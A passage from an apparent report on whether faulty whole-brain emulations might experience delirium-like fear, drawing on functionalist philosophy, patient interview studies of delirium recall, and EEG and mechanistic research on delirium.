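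Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The experts considered brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of it. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider such minds likely or important were probably overrepresented, so the figure is poor evidence of what scientists and philosophers in general think.

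### The functionalist reply

Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and that the material does not matter as long as it can support the same pattern. In the best-known defence of this view, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that any functional duplicate of a conscious system has the same experiences as the original. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. Two systems are functional duplicates, or "isomorphs", if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine their behaviour and are in corresponding states at the time. Their states must correspond because a sleeping twin might share someone's organisation but not their experiences.

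Chalmers starts by supposing the opposite of his own view, that a silicon duplicate of a person would feel nothing. Imagine replacing the person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which seems arbitrary. If it faded, someone would be left halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe describes bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only pale pink and feels only a slight twinge. He is conscious and rational but wrong about everything he experiences, and he could never find out. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the original supposition.

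In the dancing qualia argument, a person's brain is fitted with a switch between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate. If the two gave rise to different experiences, flipping the switch would change the person's experience back and forth, perhaps between red and blue, but the person would never notice because the organisation would stay the same. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than fading qualia.

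Critics have attacked both arguments. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, replies that it would not be absurd for introspection to miss a real change in such a case. Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the replacement story begs the question, because anyone who thinks the material matters will expect experience to change as the neurons are replaced. Seth also doubts that a chip could do everything a neuron does, given cases like nitric oxide signalling. If Seth is right, Chalmers's principle could be true and still be of little use to emulations. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar materials can support the organisation that consciousness needs.

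Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a version of functionalism that looks inside the system. They use a toy example with two variables, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and an input *u*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ  *y*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ ⊕ *u*ₜ

The symbol ⊕ means that *y* takes the old value of *x* if the input is 0 and the opposite value if it is 1. An outside observer sees only *x*, so a table listing the correct output for every possible series of inputs would look the same to that observer. But holding *y* at 1 inside the original system changes what follows, and the table has no *y* to hold. Kanai and Ma require a conscious simulation to match the brain under internal interventions like this one. The table fails this test, but an emulation might pass, since it reproduces internal causal dynamics by definition.

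Kanai and Ma accept that a digital emulation would lack consciousness if consciousness requires metabolism, but they ask biological naturalists to say what metabolism contributes that another medium could not. They also question integrated information theory's assumption that the units to analyse must be pieces of hardware, and its rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that rule, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own level whatever the chips underneath were doing. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have refuted the rule, so this part of the dispute remains open.

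### Why the reply does not settle the case of a faulty emulation

Chalmers's arguments are about functional duplicates, and an emulation with a systemic error is not a functional duplicate of the original brain. If its delays are wrong, its parts no longer affect one another as the original neurons did. The story of Joe does not directly apply either, because it depends on Joe's being a rational person "suffering from no functional pathology", and a faulty emulation has a pathology that affects all of it. A delirious patient can be wrong about the year, the building he is in and whether there is water in his lungs. It would be less surprising if an emulation in a similar condition were also wrong about its own feelings than if Joe were. It might report terror while feeling almost nothing, or the reverse.

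A functionalist can say more by comparing a faulty emulation with a biological brain that has the same fault. Suppose an emulation's only fault is that acetylcholine has too little effect. It is then a functional duplicate of a possible biological brain with that fault, and by Chalmers's principle it would have whatever experiences that brain would have. His thought experiments support the principle only for healthy people, but it would be strange if the material a mind runs on mattered only when the mind was sick. Patients who have taken acetylcholine-blocking drugs have roughly this kind of brain, so their experiences are evidence about the emulation, unless delirious patients are awake but unconscious, as some have claimed. A numerical artefact from an overlong time step may have no counterpart in any living brain. In that case, functionalism allows the emulation to have experiences, but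 we can't infer from it what they would be.

Kanai and Ma offer another way to deal with imperfect copies. They assume that a small change in a system's organisation can make only a small change in its experience:

difference in experience ≤ *L* × difference in organisation

Here *L* is a constant that sets how sensitive experience is to organisation. If the assumption is true and *L* is modest, an emulation with slight errors would have almost the same experience as the original person. That counts against small faults causing either clean failure or frightened confusion. Kanai and Ma do not claim to know the value of *L*, or how to measure differences in organisation or experience. In delirium, a drug can leave nearly all of a brain's wiring intact and still convince a patient that the nurses are trying to kill him. If that counts as a small change in organisation, *L* must be large, and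 an emulation that was almost right could be terrified or feel nothing.

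## What delirious patients remember, and what missing memories show

Accounts from people who have recovered from delirium are the main evidence for step 4 of the argument above, that people in delirium are often terrified. These accounts are also relevant to a gap in the functionalist reply. If delirious patients are awake but have no experiences, an emulation with the same fault would have none either, however frightened it seemed.

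### Three interview studies

*The delirium experience* (Breitbart, Gibson and Tremblay, 2002) followed 154 hospital patients with cancer and delirium. After 101 of them had fully recovered from the delirium, the researchers gave them a short questionnaire on whether they remembered being confused and, if so, how distressing the experience was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Cancer wards suit this research because delirium is the most frequent neuropsychiatric complication of advanced cancer (Bruera, Bush and colleagues, 2009, *The impact of delirium and recall on the level of distress*).

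In *Experience in Delirium*, Grover, Ghosh and Ghormode (2014) put the same questions to 203 patients at a teaching hospital in north India, at least a day after the patients had recovered. The patients' average age was only 47, and most had metabolic disturbances. In *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*, Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 77 patients with an average age of 82 at four hospitals in northern Germany. The researchers asked eleven yes-or-no questions they had written themselves and noted whatever else the patients told them.

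| Study | Interviewed | Remembered being confused | Distress or fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breitbart and colleagues | 101 | 54 (53.5%) | average distress of 3.2 out of 4 among those who remembered |
| Grover and colleagues | 203 | 71 (35%) | 61 of the 71 were distressed |
| Tietgen and colleagues | 77 | 66 (85.7%) | 52 of the 77 (67.5%) mainly felt fear or anxiety |

The share of patients who remember their delirium ranges from about a third to more than four-fifths, and Grover and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it ranged from 28% to 94%. Fuller (2016), in *Delirium recall*, reviewed 12 studies and found that most participants remembered their delirium and that fear was a common theme.

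Part of the spread probably comes from what counts as remembering. In the German study, 66 patients recalled feeling confused, but only 49 could describe it in detail, so recall was about 64% by the stricter measure. Tietgen and colleagues also write in their discussion that about a third of the participants could not recall the delirium, which fits the 36% who gave no detailed comments better than the 14% who remembered no confusion.

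Asking patients whether they remember being confused can also mislead. A patient who remembers the nurses holding her prisoner, and still believes they did, may answer no because she does not think she was confused. Another who remembers nothing may answer yes because her daughter has told her about the confusion.

The studies also measured fear differently. Tietgen and colleagues asked patients directly about anxiety, while Grover and colleagues had patients describe the episode in their own words. In Grover's study, 30 of the distressed patients mentioned fear, which is 42% of the patients who remembered the delirium and 15% of everyone interviewed.

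Distress was also much milder in India than in the cancer study. Of the 61 distressed patients, 18 called their distress mild, 32 moderate, 10 severe and 1 very severe. If these grades are scored from 1 to 4 and the ten undistressed patients are scored 0, the average is about 1.6, half the figure for the cancer patients. On this evidence, delirium is often frightening for those who remember it, but "terrified" describes only some of them. Step 4 should therefore be a little weaker than stated above.

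### What patients describe

In the German study, 46 patients reported visual hallucinations and 17 reported auditory ones. Some called their fear "indescribable" or "inhuman". One patient thought the hospital was a fake and the staff were murderers. Another was sure they were in a death chamber and that nobody would admit it. A third did not want to go to the hospital because they expected to have a kidney taken out there.

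Other memories were merely strange. One patient remembered rain running down the walls of the room and a very large tadpole that came in with the water and ate the plants. Another remembered sitting with a friend in a tent where someone was selling furniture. About a third of the patients remembered bizarre or even funny moments, so the same illness can cause both terror and amusement, perhaps in the same person on the same day.

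The Indian patients gave similar accounts. One saw predatory animals and rated the distress as very severe. Another felt insects crawling all over their body, and a third mistook their own children for someone else's. But one patient described a dream-like experience that was only mildly distressing, and ten of the 71 who remembered their delirium were not distressed by it. So confusion without distress, the second of the three possible outcomes for an emulation, occurs in people, although it seems less common than frightened confusion among those who remember.

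Hypoactive delirium is relevant to the earlier worry about silent emulations. Breitbart and colleagues found that these quiet patients were just as distressed as agitated ones. This is the best available evidence that a silent patient can be suffering, but it is not strong. Grover and colleagues point out that this study of cancer patients sorted them into types by a single item on a rating scale. Their own study had only 13 hypoactive patients, 3 of whom remembered being confused, and the German study had only 6 hypoactive patients.

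Despite these small numbers, quiet delirium is the most frequent form in people with cancer, according to the review *Delirium in Palliative Care*. At one cancer centre, the main medical team missed 61% of the delirium cases that a palliative care specialist diagnosed. Researchers who rely on referrals from ward staff will tend to interview the noisier patients.

### Severity and recall

In the cancer study, impaired short-term memory was the strongest predictor of whether patients remembered their delirium, with an odds ratio of 38.4 (1 would mean no association). Presumably, patients with worse short-term memory were more likely to forget, because a brain that cannot retain an event for a few minutes is unlikely to retain it for a week.

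The effect of severity is less clear. According to Grover and colleagues, patients with more severe delirium remembered less in the cancer study but more in the Indian study. Of the 66 Indian patients whose scores suggested only subsyndromal delirium, 16 (24%) remembered being confused, compared with 55 of the other 137 (40%).

Grover and colleagues list several differences that might explain the contradiction, including the patients' ages, their illnesses, the rating scales and the severity of the delirium. Most of the cancer patients had moderate to severe delirium, while a third of the Indian patients may not have had the full syndrome. Recall could therefore rise with severity at first and then fall, because patients with mild delirium have little to remember and those with very severe delirium store little of the experience. This guess fits both studies, but neither tested it.

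If the guess is right, patients' reports mostly cover the middle of the range and contain the least about the states closest to stupor and coma. Interviews with an emulation after its repair might have the same weakness. The emulation could say a lot about the versions that were moderately wrong and nothing about the worst ones, and an operator could easily mistake the lack of reports for evidence that the worst versions had felt nothing.

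### Lasting effects

When Tietgen and colleagues interviewed their patients, 45 of the 77 said the experience still affected them, and 33 were afraid of another episode. Four were ashamed of how they had behaved, and one patient went back to the intensive care unit to apologise. The researchers telephoned 29 of the patients three months later. Ten were still distressed or feared another delirium, including one who called being strapped down the worst experience of their life.

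*Persistent delusional memories after postoperative delirium* (Stańska, Klapkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer aftermath. A woman in her late sixties became delirious in January 2024, several weeks after a heart valve operation. She gave the year as 1924. She believed that the staff were mocking her, showing films of her and her husband on the ward, and forcing tablets down her throat. By mid-February she was fully oriented and could discuss her illness sensibly. But for almost a year she went on insisting that the abuse had really happened, despite psychotherapy and explanations of delirium.

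In November 2025, she told the ward psychologist that the events had probably come from "a mental disorder" and apologised for her accusations. Her memories were still vivid, but now seemed to her like a dream. The Barcelona doctor had a similar but shorter experience, believing in his other life for some days after waking. Stańska and colleagues say that most patients recognise such memories as at least partly unreal, so her case is unusual.

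They also cite research that links frightening memories and delusions from hospital wards to later post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression. The link does not prove that delirium causes these problems, since a patient who nearly died may have both more delirium and more real events to be traumatised by. Still, distress can continue after the confusion ends, and a repaired emulation that kept its memories might have a similar problem. Unlike a patient's delusions, any belief it had that strangers had tampered with its mind would be true, which would be an additional difficulty.

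### The patients nobody could interview

Researchers can interview only patients who survive, recover and are able to talk. Grover and colleagues began with 322 patients, but 40 died while delirious, 75 left the hospital still delirious, and the researchers lost track of four. These 119 patients resembled the others in age, illness and similar measures, but nobody could ask them what their delirium had been like. In the cancer study, 53 of the 154 patients never fully recovered from their delirium.

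Delirium is especially common among the dying. *Delirium in Palliative Care* cites a figure of about 90% for patients who died in an acute palliative care unit. Their delirium might have been more frightening than average because they were so ill, or less frightening because they were closer to coma. Evidence is also limited for people with dementia, who are at the highest risk of delirium. The German study excluded patients with severe dementia, and only 10 of the 203 Indian patients showed signs of possible dementia.

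Forgetting leaves an even larger gap. If every report in the Indian study was accurate, 61 of the 203 patients had a distressing delirium, 10 had one that did not distress them, and the other 132 do not remember theirs. The true share of distressed patients could be as low as 30%, if everyone who forgot had been calm, or as high as 95%, if everyone who forgot had been distressed. Including the 119 patients who died or left widens the range to between 19% and 97%, and interviews after recovery cannot narrow it.

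Researchers can measure distress while patients are delirious. *Validation of the 4AT for assessing recovery from delirium* reports a study that did this in older hospital patients (the 4AT is a brief bedside test for delirium). At the first assessment, 76 of 118 delirious patients (64%) had some distress, and 29 (25%) had moderate to severe distress. Across the whole study, distress was present in 63% of the assessments that found delirium and 25% of those that found recovery. Moderate to severe distress occurred only during delirium.

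The sample presumably included many people who would later forget their delirium. If 64% of a group are distressed and 65% later forget, as in India, at least 29% must have been distressed and forgotten it. The two figures come from very different groups of patients, so this is only an illustration, but it makes it hard to believe that the people who forget were nearly always calm.

These ratings can also be wrong, because a drowsy patient may show few signs of fear and a confused one may give misleading answers. *Delirium‐Related Distress of Hospitalised Older Adults* notes that relatives and nurses often find delirium distressing to witness. In the cancer study, spouses and other caregivers rated their own distress at 3.75 out of 4, above the patients' 3.2. A distressed relative may therefore overestimate a patient's fear. Still, 36% of patients had no distress at the first assessment,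 which suggests that a good deal of delirium is not frightening, at least at the time of assessment.

### Reconstruction

A patient's account may also be wrong. By the time of the interview, relatives have explained what happened, and the patient has had days to turn fragments of memory into a story, as people do with dreams. Patients' sense of time is particularly unreliable. In the German study, 34 patients thought their delirium had been shorter than their charts showed, 3 thought it had been longer, and 15 could not estimate its length.

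Sceptics could go further and suggest that the brain made up the frightening world while waking, rather than during the delirium. The Barcelona doctor's story does not rule this out.

The Polish woman's case is better evidence, because the hospital recorded what she said at the time. Notes from late January 2024 describe anxiety, tearfulness and attempts to leave her bed, along with her beliefs about the films and the tablets. She told the same story for months afterwards. She might have added details later, but she was already complaining of persecution while delirious, so she did not invent it on waking.

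Comparing patients' accounts with their caregivers' gives weaker support. In *Delirium in advanced cancer leading to distress in patients* (2009), most patients and all their caregivers vividly remembered the delirium, and their descriptions were consistent. But some of that agreement could have come from patients and caregivers talking to each other.

This evidence suggests that a patient's report that she was afraid, and of what, is more trustworthy than her account of the order and length of events. An emulation would allow a better check, because its operators could record its activity and whatever it said throughout a run, then compare the recording with its later account.

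### Are delirious people conscious?

In *Consciousness as a Memory System*, Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022) propose that people with delirium are "awake-but-not-conscious". They define consciousness as a person's own experience of perceiving, thinking, feeling and acting, so on their view a delirious patient who screams at the nurses feels no fear.

Their argument starts from the idea that consciousness evolved as part of episodic memory, the system that stores particular events. They think that every region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contributes its own part of experience. For example, damage to the visual cortex can take away conscious sight while the person can still hear and think. They know of no single cortical region whose loss makes a person unconscious, which suggests to them that only disturbing most or all of the cortex could do that. They think delirium is such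 a disturbance.

Delirious people run, undress and eat, but they cannot sustain a coherent train of thought or action, and they achieve only basic goals, such as taking off their clothes because they are warm. Budson and colleagues suggest that patients do this without awareness or control, and that this is why they form no episodic memories of it. Healthy people do something similar when they set out for the post office but drive to work without noticing. *The Current of Consciousness* (Friedman, Turk and Budson, 2023) repeats the proposal and notes that delirious people do not appear to have conscious control of their actions.

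If this is right, it is very good news for emulations, because a systemic error that caused the equivalent of delirium would also remove experience.

The obvious difficulty is that between 35% and 86% of patients in the three interview studies recalled being confused, and some described it at length. These memories are a particular problem for the theory that, in Friedman and colleagues' summary, the experience of consciousness is itself a memory. If so, it is hard to see how a patient could have a vivid episodic memory of being terrified without having been conscious of the terror.

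Delirium fluctuates, and some of the memories probably come from the clearer spells in between. But a memory full of things that only a delirious person would have seen, such as predators roaming the ward, most likely comes from the delirium itself. A defender could reply that the brain creates these memories during recovery, but the notes on the Polish woman count against this, at least in her case.

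Patients also remember doing more than Budson and colleagues allow. One of the German patients found the room full of arithmetic problems and was very busy solving them. Another expected a transfer to a rehabilitation clinic in northern Italy and worried about how to arrange the journey home. Planning a trip, even an imaginary one, is not a basic goal like getting undressed. Driving a familiar route may need little awareness because the driver has done it hundreds of times, but most patients have had no such practice at escaping from nurses they believe are murderers in disguise.

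The theory may not support the proposal. Budson and colleagues think that each region of the cortex can be conscious without help from a central region. A disturbance that impaired every region but stopped none from working should then leave patchy, distorted experience, perhaps with frightening visions and very little reasoning. Their view of dementia is closer to this, since they think it impairs more and more domains of consciousness as it spreads through the cortex. Delirium would remove experience completely only if it stopped every region from working, and that seems unlikely in a patient who talks, sees animals and recognises her husband.

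Lack of control over one's actions is also poor evidence that someone is unconscious. People rarely control their dreams but can still be frightened by them. Friedman and colleagues themselves describe research on patients with acute brain injury who did not respond at the bedside. About 15% of these patients had brain activity that suggested they were conscious and responding to spoken commands. Since unresponsive patients may be conscious, disorganised movement does not show that a delirious person is unconscious.

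The proposal therefore seems wrong about patients who remember their delirium in detail. It could still be true of some other patients, particularly those close to stupor. This supplies most of what the functionalist reply was missing. If functionalism is true, an emulation that functionally duplicated a delirious brain would have frightening experiences at least some of the time.

### Forgetting is not the same as feeling nothing

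Someone who remembers nothing of a delirium may have had no experiences, or may have had experiences that left no lasting memory. Budson and colleagues accept that people can have experiences without lasting memories in other conditions, noting that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new episodic memories, can still consciously perceive things and make decisions. In *Memory and Consciousness*, a reply to their article, Madan (2023) also argues that consciousness is possible without episodic memory, citing studies of animals.

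*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes three people in whom inflammation had damaged the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. One of them forgot events within seconds or minutes. All three were awake, spoke normally and could describe what they were experiencing, but they repeatedly felt that they had only just become conscious. One said he felt as if he had just woken up, and another said he seemed to have had a three-minute nap.

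As far as anyone could tell, the patients had not been asleep. The first two were never unresponsive during their examinations. They had apparently been conscious a few minutes earlier but remembered nothing of it. A person who is convinced they were unconscious can therefore be mistaken, and so can a patient who says after a delirium, "I wasn't there at all."

These patients had damage mostly in and around the hippocampus, and much of their cortex still worked, whereas delirium disturbs the whole brain. Their cases therefore don't show that everyone who forgets a delirium had experiences during it. Servais and colleagues also accept that a version of the memory theory could be true. Perhaps a continuous stream of experience requires the brain to link each moment to the one before, and if this linking fails, a person is aware of the present but cut off from what came just before. In a deep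 delirium, the linking might fail so badly that only disconnected flashes of experience remain. Whether they would be frightening is unknown. Activity in the rest of the brain during the delirium is better evidence on these points than the patient's later memories.

Missing memories would be even less informative in an emulation. If a human emulation's connection strengths stayed fixed at values taken from a map, as in the fly models, it probably could not store new memories for long, because learning changes the strengths of synapses. It could be terrified for an hour and remember nothing of it, however conscious it had been. Operators would have to question it during the run.

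### Does forgotten fear count?

Suppose a patient spends a night convinced that the nurses are murderers and remembers nothing of it in the morning. Forgetting may spare her some of the lasting effects. Of the 132 patients in India who did not remember being confused, 113 were not distressed about the gap in their memory. But whether the night itself was bad for her is a moral question rather than a medical one.

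Fear during delirium was most plausibly bad for the patient even if she later forgot it. Fear is unpleasant while it lasts, and losing the memory later does not change how it felt. Metzinger's four conditions for suffering all concern a system's state at the time, and none requires it to remember anything afterwards. If suffering mattered only when it became part of the life a person looks back on, the terror of patients who die delirious would not matter, and someone who hurt a patient would be excused if he then gave her a drug to erase the memory.

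Memory can still affect how much a person suffers during the episode. A patient who forgets everything within a few minutes cannot spend the night dreading what the nurses will do in the morning. But she also forgets being told that she is safe, so each new fright may be as bad as the first. It is unclear which effect is usually larger.

Emulations could have no memory at all of earlier distress. Suppose a team starts a faulty emulation 500 times from the same scan, lets each run last an hour and then deletes it. If every run is frightened throughout, that adds up to 500 hours of fear that no surviving copy will remember. The version that finally works will remember the original person's life up to the scan and then waking up well, and it could honestly tell the team that nothing bad had happened to it.

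## How a disturbance of the whole brain produces delirium, stupor or coma

The argument for frightened confusion begins with the claim that unrelated disturbances of the whole brain tend to produce the same syndrome. Two American doctors, John Romano and George Engel, collected the first good evidence for this in the 1940s using the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. In a healthy, awake adult, the rhythm at the back of the head usually runs at 8 to 13 waves per second, or hertz (Hz), a range called alpha. Theta waves are slower, at about 4 to 8 Hz, and delta waves are slower still.

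Romano and Engel recorded the EEGs of patients with delirium caused by heart disease, lung disease or poisoning. The patients' brain rhythms slowed as their thinking got worse and returned to normal when a treatment such as oxygen restored their thinking, as Yamanashi, Nishiguchi and Shinozaki recount in *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* (2025).

### Thin air, insulin and alcohol

Patients with different illnesses also differ in age, medication and much else, which makes it hard to compare one cause of delirium with another. Engel, Webb and Ferris (1945), in *Quantitative Electroencephalographic Studies of Anoxia in Humans*, avoided this problem by testing several causes on the same healthy people. Ten medical students and staff members sat in a decompression chamber while the air thinned to the equivalent of 10,000 to 16,000 feet. The researchers counted the waves in each of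 200 consecutive seconds and took the average. At ground level, one subject had ten waves in 23% of the seconds, nine in 55%, eight in 19% and seven in 3%:

0.23 × 10 + 0.55 × 9 + 0.19 × 8 + 0.03 × 7 = 8.98 waves per second

At 16,000 feet, the same subject's average fell to 8.28 waves per second. The drop among subjects tested at that height ranged from 0.65 to 1.35, which is too little to notice by looking at the trace. Most of the slowing appeared within five minutes, and it usually disappeared within ten minutes of the return to ground level.

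Four subjects also had an injection of insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and on another occasion drank 100 millilitres of nearly pure alcohol in five minutes. Thin air, low blood sugar and early drunkenness each slowed the EEG by roughly the same amount. They also impaired the subjects' thinking to a similar degree, as far as the researchers could judge from observation and a subtraction test.

The subjects' moods differed greatly between thin air, alcohol and insulin. One subject, K, was boisterous in thin air, and on alcohol he became exaggeratedly jolly almost before he had finished drinking. On insulin, he was quiet and anxious and kept asking for reassurance about how the experiment would turn out. All four subjects became anxious on insulin, although the least anxious had lower blood sugar than the most anxious. Engel and colleagues attributed the difference in mood between conditions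 to familiarity, because the subjects were used to altitude and drinking but had never had low blood sugar before. Low blood sugar also makes the body release adrenaline, which could have caused some of the anxiety.

This experiment is some of the best evidence for step 1 of the argument, since each subject's brain responded to three chemically different disturbances in much the same way. But there were only four subjects, their impairment was mild, and the researchers knew what each had taken. The results also support only part of what the argument needs, because the three disturbances had a common effect on thinking but not on emotion.

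### Delirium as organ failure

Engel and Romano (1959), in *Delirium, A Syndrome of Cerebral Insufficiency*, presented delirium as the brain's version of kidney or heart failure. An organ fails when its metabolism can no longer keep its cells working, or when too many of them have died. They associated delirium with the first kind of failure, which is more reversible, and dementia with the second. They thought fainting was essentially the same process as delirium, compressed into a few seconds.

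They described how delirium deepens. At first the patient has trouble concentrating but can hide it by trying harder. When effort is no longer enough, the patient loses track of the day of the week, and later of the month and year. Next the patient becomes confused about where they are, and may mistake voices in the hall for friends' voices or furniture for a person. Speech becomes a mutter, and stupor and coma follow. The EEG slows at each stage. At about 5 to 6 waves per second, opening the eyes no longer interrupts the rhythm as it does in a healthy person. In coma the waves are irregular and slow to 1 to 3 per second.

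The severity of delirium corresponds to how far the brain's rhythm has slowed from the patient's own normal rate. Someone whose rhythm usually runs at 11 or 12 waves per second can be moderately delirious at 8 or 9, a rate that would be normal for another person.

Engel and Romano considered a general slowing of the EEG essential to delirium, so the link between the two was partly true by definition. Some of their observations do not depend on that definition. In pernicious anaemia, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B12, treatment improved the EEG and the patients' awareness together, well before the level of haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier, had risen. Something other than a shortage of oxygen must therefore have impaired both.

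They also found disturbances that affected the whole brain without causing delirium. Steroid hormones made some patients psychotic, usually without slowing or loss of awareness. Quinacrine, a malaria drug, made healthy people more vigilant and sped up their EEGs, and the resulting syndrome differed clinically from delirium. Step 1 is therefore too broad. An emulation whose neurons all fired a little too readily might resemble a person on quinacrine more than a delirious patient.

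Engel and Romano admitted a weakness in the idea of insufficiency. If a delirious brain is short of energy, it should use less oxygen, but researchers had found a marked and consistent fall in oxygen use only in coma. In delirium, the results varied. Engel and Romano blamed crude assessments of the patients' mental state. They may have been right, but we would also expect the results to vary if many delirious brains had enough energy and were using it badly.

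Many patients seem to become delirious at night, but Engel and Romano found that the underlying metabolic disturbance had generally not changed. The patients were already delirious, and they became more anxious in the dark because they had less to orient them and no familiar people nearby. An emulation with a constant fault could likewise get better and worse depending on what its operators let it see and hear.

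### Failing energy, chemical imbalance and inflammation

Researchers now describe several ways an illness outside the brain can disturb the whole brain. The simplest is an energy shortage. Neurons need a constant supply of oxygen and glucose to keep signalling, and Engel and Romano cite recordings in which the EEG changed six to eight seconds after tissue oxygen began to fall. An energy shortage can also alter the brain's chemistry. Cells make acetylcholine from choline and a product of the breakdown of glucose, fats and amino acids, so severe malnutrition or low blood sugar may reduce its supply, according to *Mechanisms underlying delirium in patients with critical illness* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

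The second route is an imbalance of neuromodulators, especially acetylcholine. Acetylcholine acts on the loops between the cortex and the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that sustain the alpha rhythm and regulate alertness. Scopolamine, a drug that blocks acetylcholine in the brain, slows the EEG much as delirium does. Many researchers conclude that delirium involves too little acetylcholine, often with too much dopamine. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, can cause agitation, confusion and hallucinations.

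The evidence from patients does not fit neatly with the idea that delirium comes from too little acetylcholine and too much dopamine. Fan and colleagues describe a trial of a drug that slows the breakdown of acetylcholine. The drug should have helped if a deficit were the problem, but the treated patients had longer and more severe delirium than those on a placebo, and more of them died, though the two groups may have differed from the start. Among patients with hip fractures, those with delirium had less dopamine in their spinal fluid than the others. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine, worked no better than a placebo against delirium in intensive care.

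Thomas, Hestermann and colleagues (2008), in *Serum anticholinergic activity and cerebral cholinergic dysfunction*, measured how strongly the blood of 60 hospital patients over 80 blocked acetylcholine receptors. This blocking activity did not differ significantly between patients with and without delirium and was unrelated to their EEGs. One woman, whose doctors attributed her delirium to the antidepressant amitriptyline, had more than four times the average level. Blocking acetylcholine can apparently make a person delirious, but many people become delirious some other way. Thomas and colleagues also suspect that the blood test is a poor guide to acetylcholine in the brain, which limits what can be concluded from the negative result.

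The third route is inflammation. Katona, Azamfirei and colleagues (2026), in *Postoperative Delirium Across the Perioperative Pathway*, explain how an operation on a hip could disturb the brain:

1. Damaged tissue releases molecules that set off the immune system.
2. Immune cells release cytokines, the signalling proteins of inflammation, into the blood.
3. The cytokines loosen the seals between the cells that line the brain's blood vessels.
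4. Inflammatory signals reach the microglia, the brain's own immune cells, which release more cytokines and reactive oxygen compounds.
5. These substances alter synapses and can injure neurons.

Much of the evidence for the later steps comes from mice, which cannot be diagnosed with human delirium. The evidence from patients is mixed. *Genetic and Molecular Mechanisms of Synaptic Plasticity in Perioperative Delirium* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of critically ill patients in which three cytokines predicted delirium the next day, but interleukin-1β, prominent in the animal work, did not. One of the three normally dampens inflammation, so a high level may only reflect the strength of the patient's immune response.

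The routes reinforce one another. Fan and colleagues describe a loop in which inflammation speeds up the breakdown of acetylcholine, which normally restrains inflammation. An emulation that leaves out both the immune system and neuromodulators could not enter this loop, but it could still have the kind of fault the loop produces. Liu and colleagues argue that reversible changes in how well synapses work may explain some episodes without any loss of synapses. Such changes are similar to a parameter error in an emulation.

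### Where the routes might meet

Two proposals try to explain how such different causes could lead to one syndrome. One is the psychiatrist José Maldonado's systems integration failure hypothesis, which De Almeida, Kawai and colleagues summarise in *The Challenges of Diagnosing, Managing, and Preventing Pediatric Delirium* (2025). Under this hypothesis, inflammation, ageing neurons, disrupted body clocks, chemical imbalance and poor sensory processing interact until the brain can no longer combine the work of its parts. Whether the result is agitation, drowsiness or something else depends on which of these factors dominate and how vulnerable the patient was beforehand.

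This fits the variety that doctors see. But it allows for almost any cause and any set of symptoms, so it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it.

The anaesthetist Robert Sanders's theory of cognitive disintegration is easier to test. On this view, normal thinking requires a certain amount of communication between the brain's networks, and delirium occurs when communication falls below a critical threshold. In symbols, with *C*₀ for a person's usual connectivity, Δ for the amount that an illness removes and θ for the threshold, a person becomes delirious when

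*C*₀ − Δ < θ

Suppose the threshold is 60 on some arbitrary scale. An illness that removes 30 units takes a healthy person from 100 to 70, which is still above the threshold, but takes a frail person from 80 to 50, which is below it. The theory can therefore explain why a bladder infection confuses one patient but not another. It also implies that the same programming error could cause the counterpart of delirium in one person's emulation but not in another's.

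If connectivity kept falling, the patient would presumably reach a second, lower threshold and lose consciousness. An emulation could be confused in the range between the two thresholds. Sanders's theory concerns the upper threshold, and this report extends it with the lower one for the comparison.

Both proposals would support the argument from delirium if they were right, because an emulation also has to combine the work of its parts. A wrong delay could disrupt communication between regions without any chemical cause. But "poor integration" describes many states, including deep sleep, and an emulation could be poorly integrated in a way that no patient has ever been.

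### Slower rhythms and weaker connections

Thomas and colleagues also measured their patients' EEGs. The figures for the main rhythm at rest were:

| Group | Patients with usable EEGs | Average rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| No cognitive impairment | 13 | 9.05 Hz |
| Dementia without delirium | 30 | 7.67 Hz |
| Delirium with dementia | 13 | 7.21 Hz |

Every delirious patient in the study also had dementia, which slows the EEG by itself, so comparing the last two groups is fairer than comparing the first and last. The last two differ by only about half a hertz. More severe delirium went with a slower peak rhythm, with a correlation of −0.46, so the rhythm accounted for about a fifth of the variation in severity. The researchers examined each patient on a single day, so the study cannot show whether a patient's rhythm slowed as they became confused.

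Other studies support the general pattern. In *Clinical EEG slowing correlates with delirium severity and predicts poor clinical outcomes* (2019), Kimchi, Neelagiri and colleagues assessed hospital patients for delirium within an hour of an EEG and found that slowing was strongly related to severity. Yamanashi and colleagues point out that slowing was also related to outcomes such as death, whereas the presence of delirium's visible symptoms was not. This fits the distinction between encephalopathy and delirium, since two people can have similarly disturbed brains when only one looks confused.

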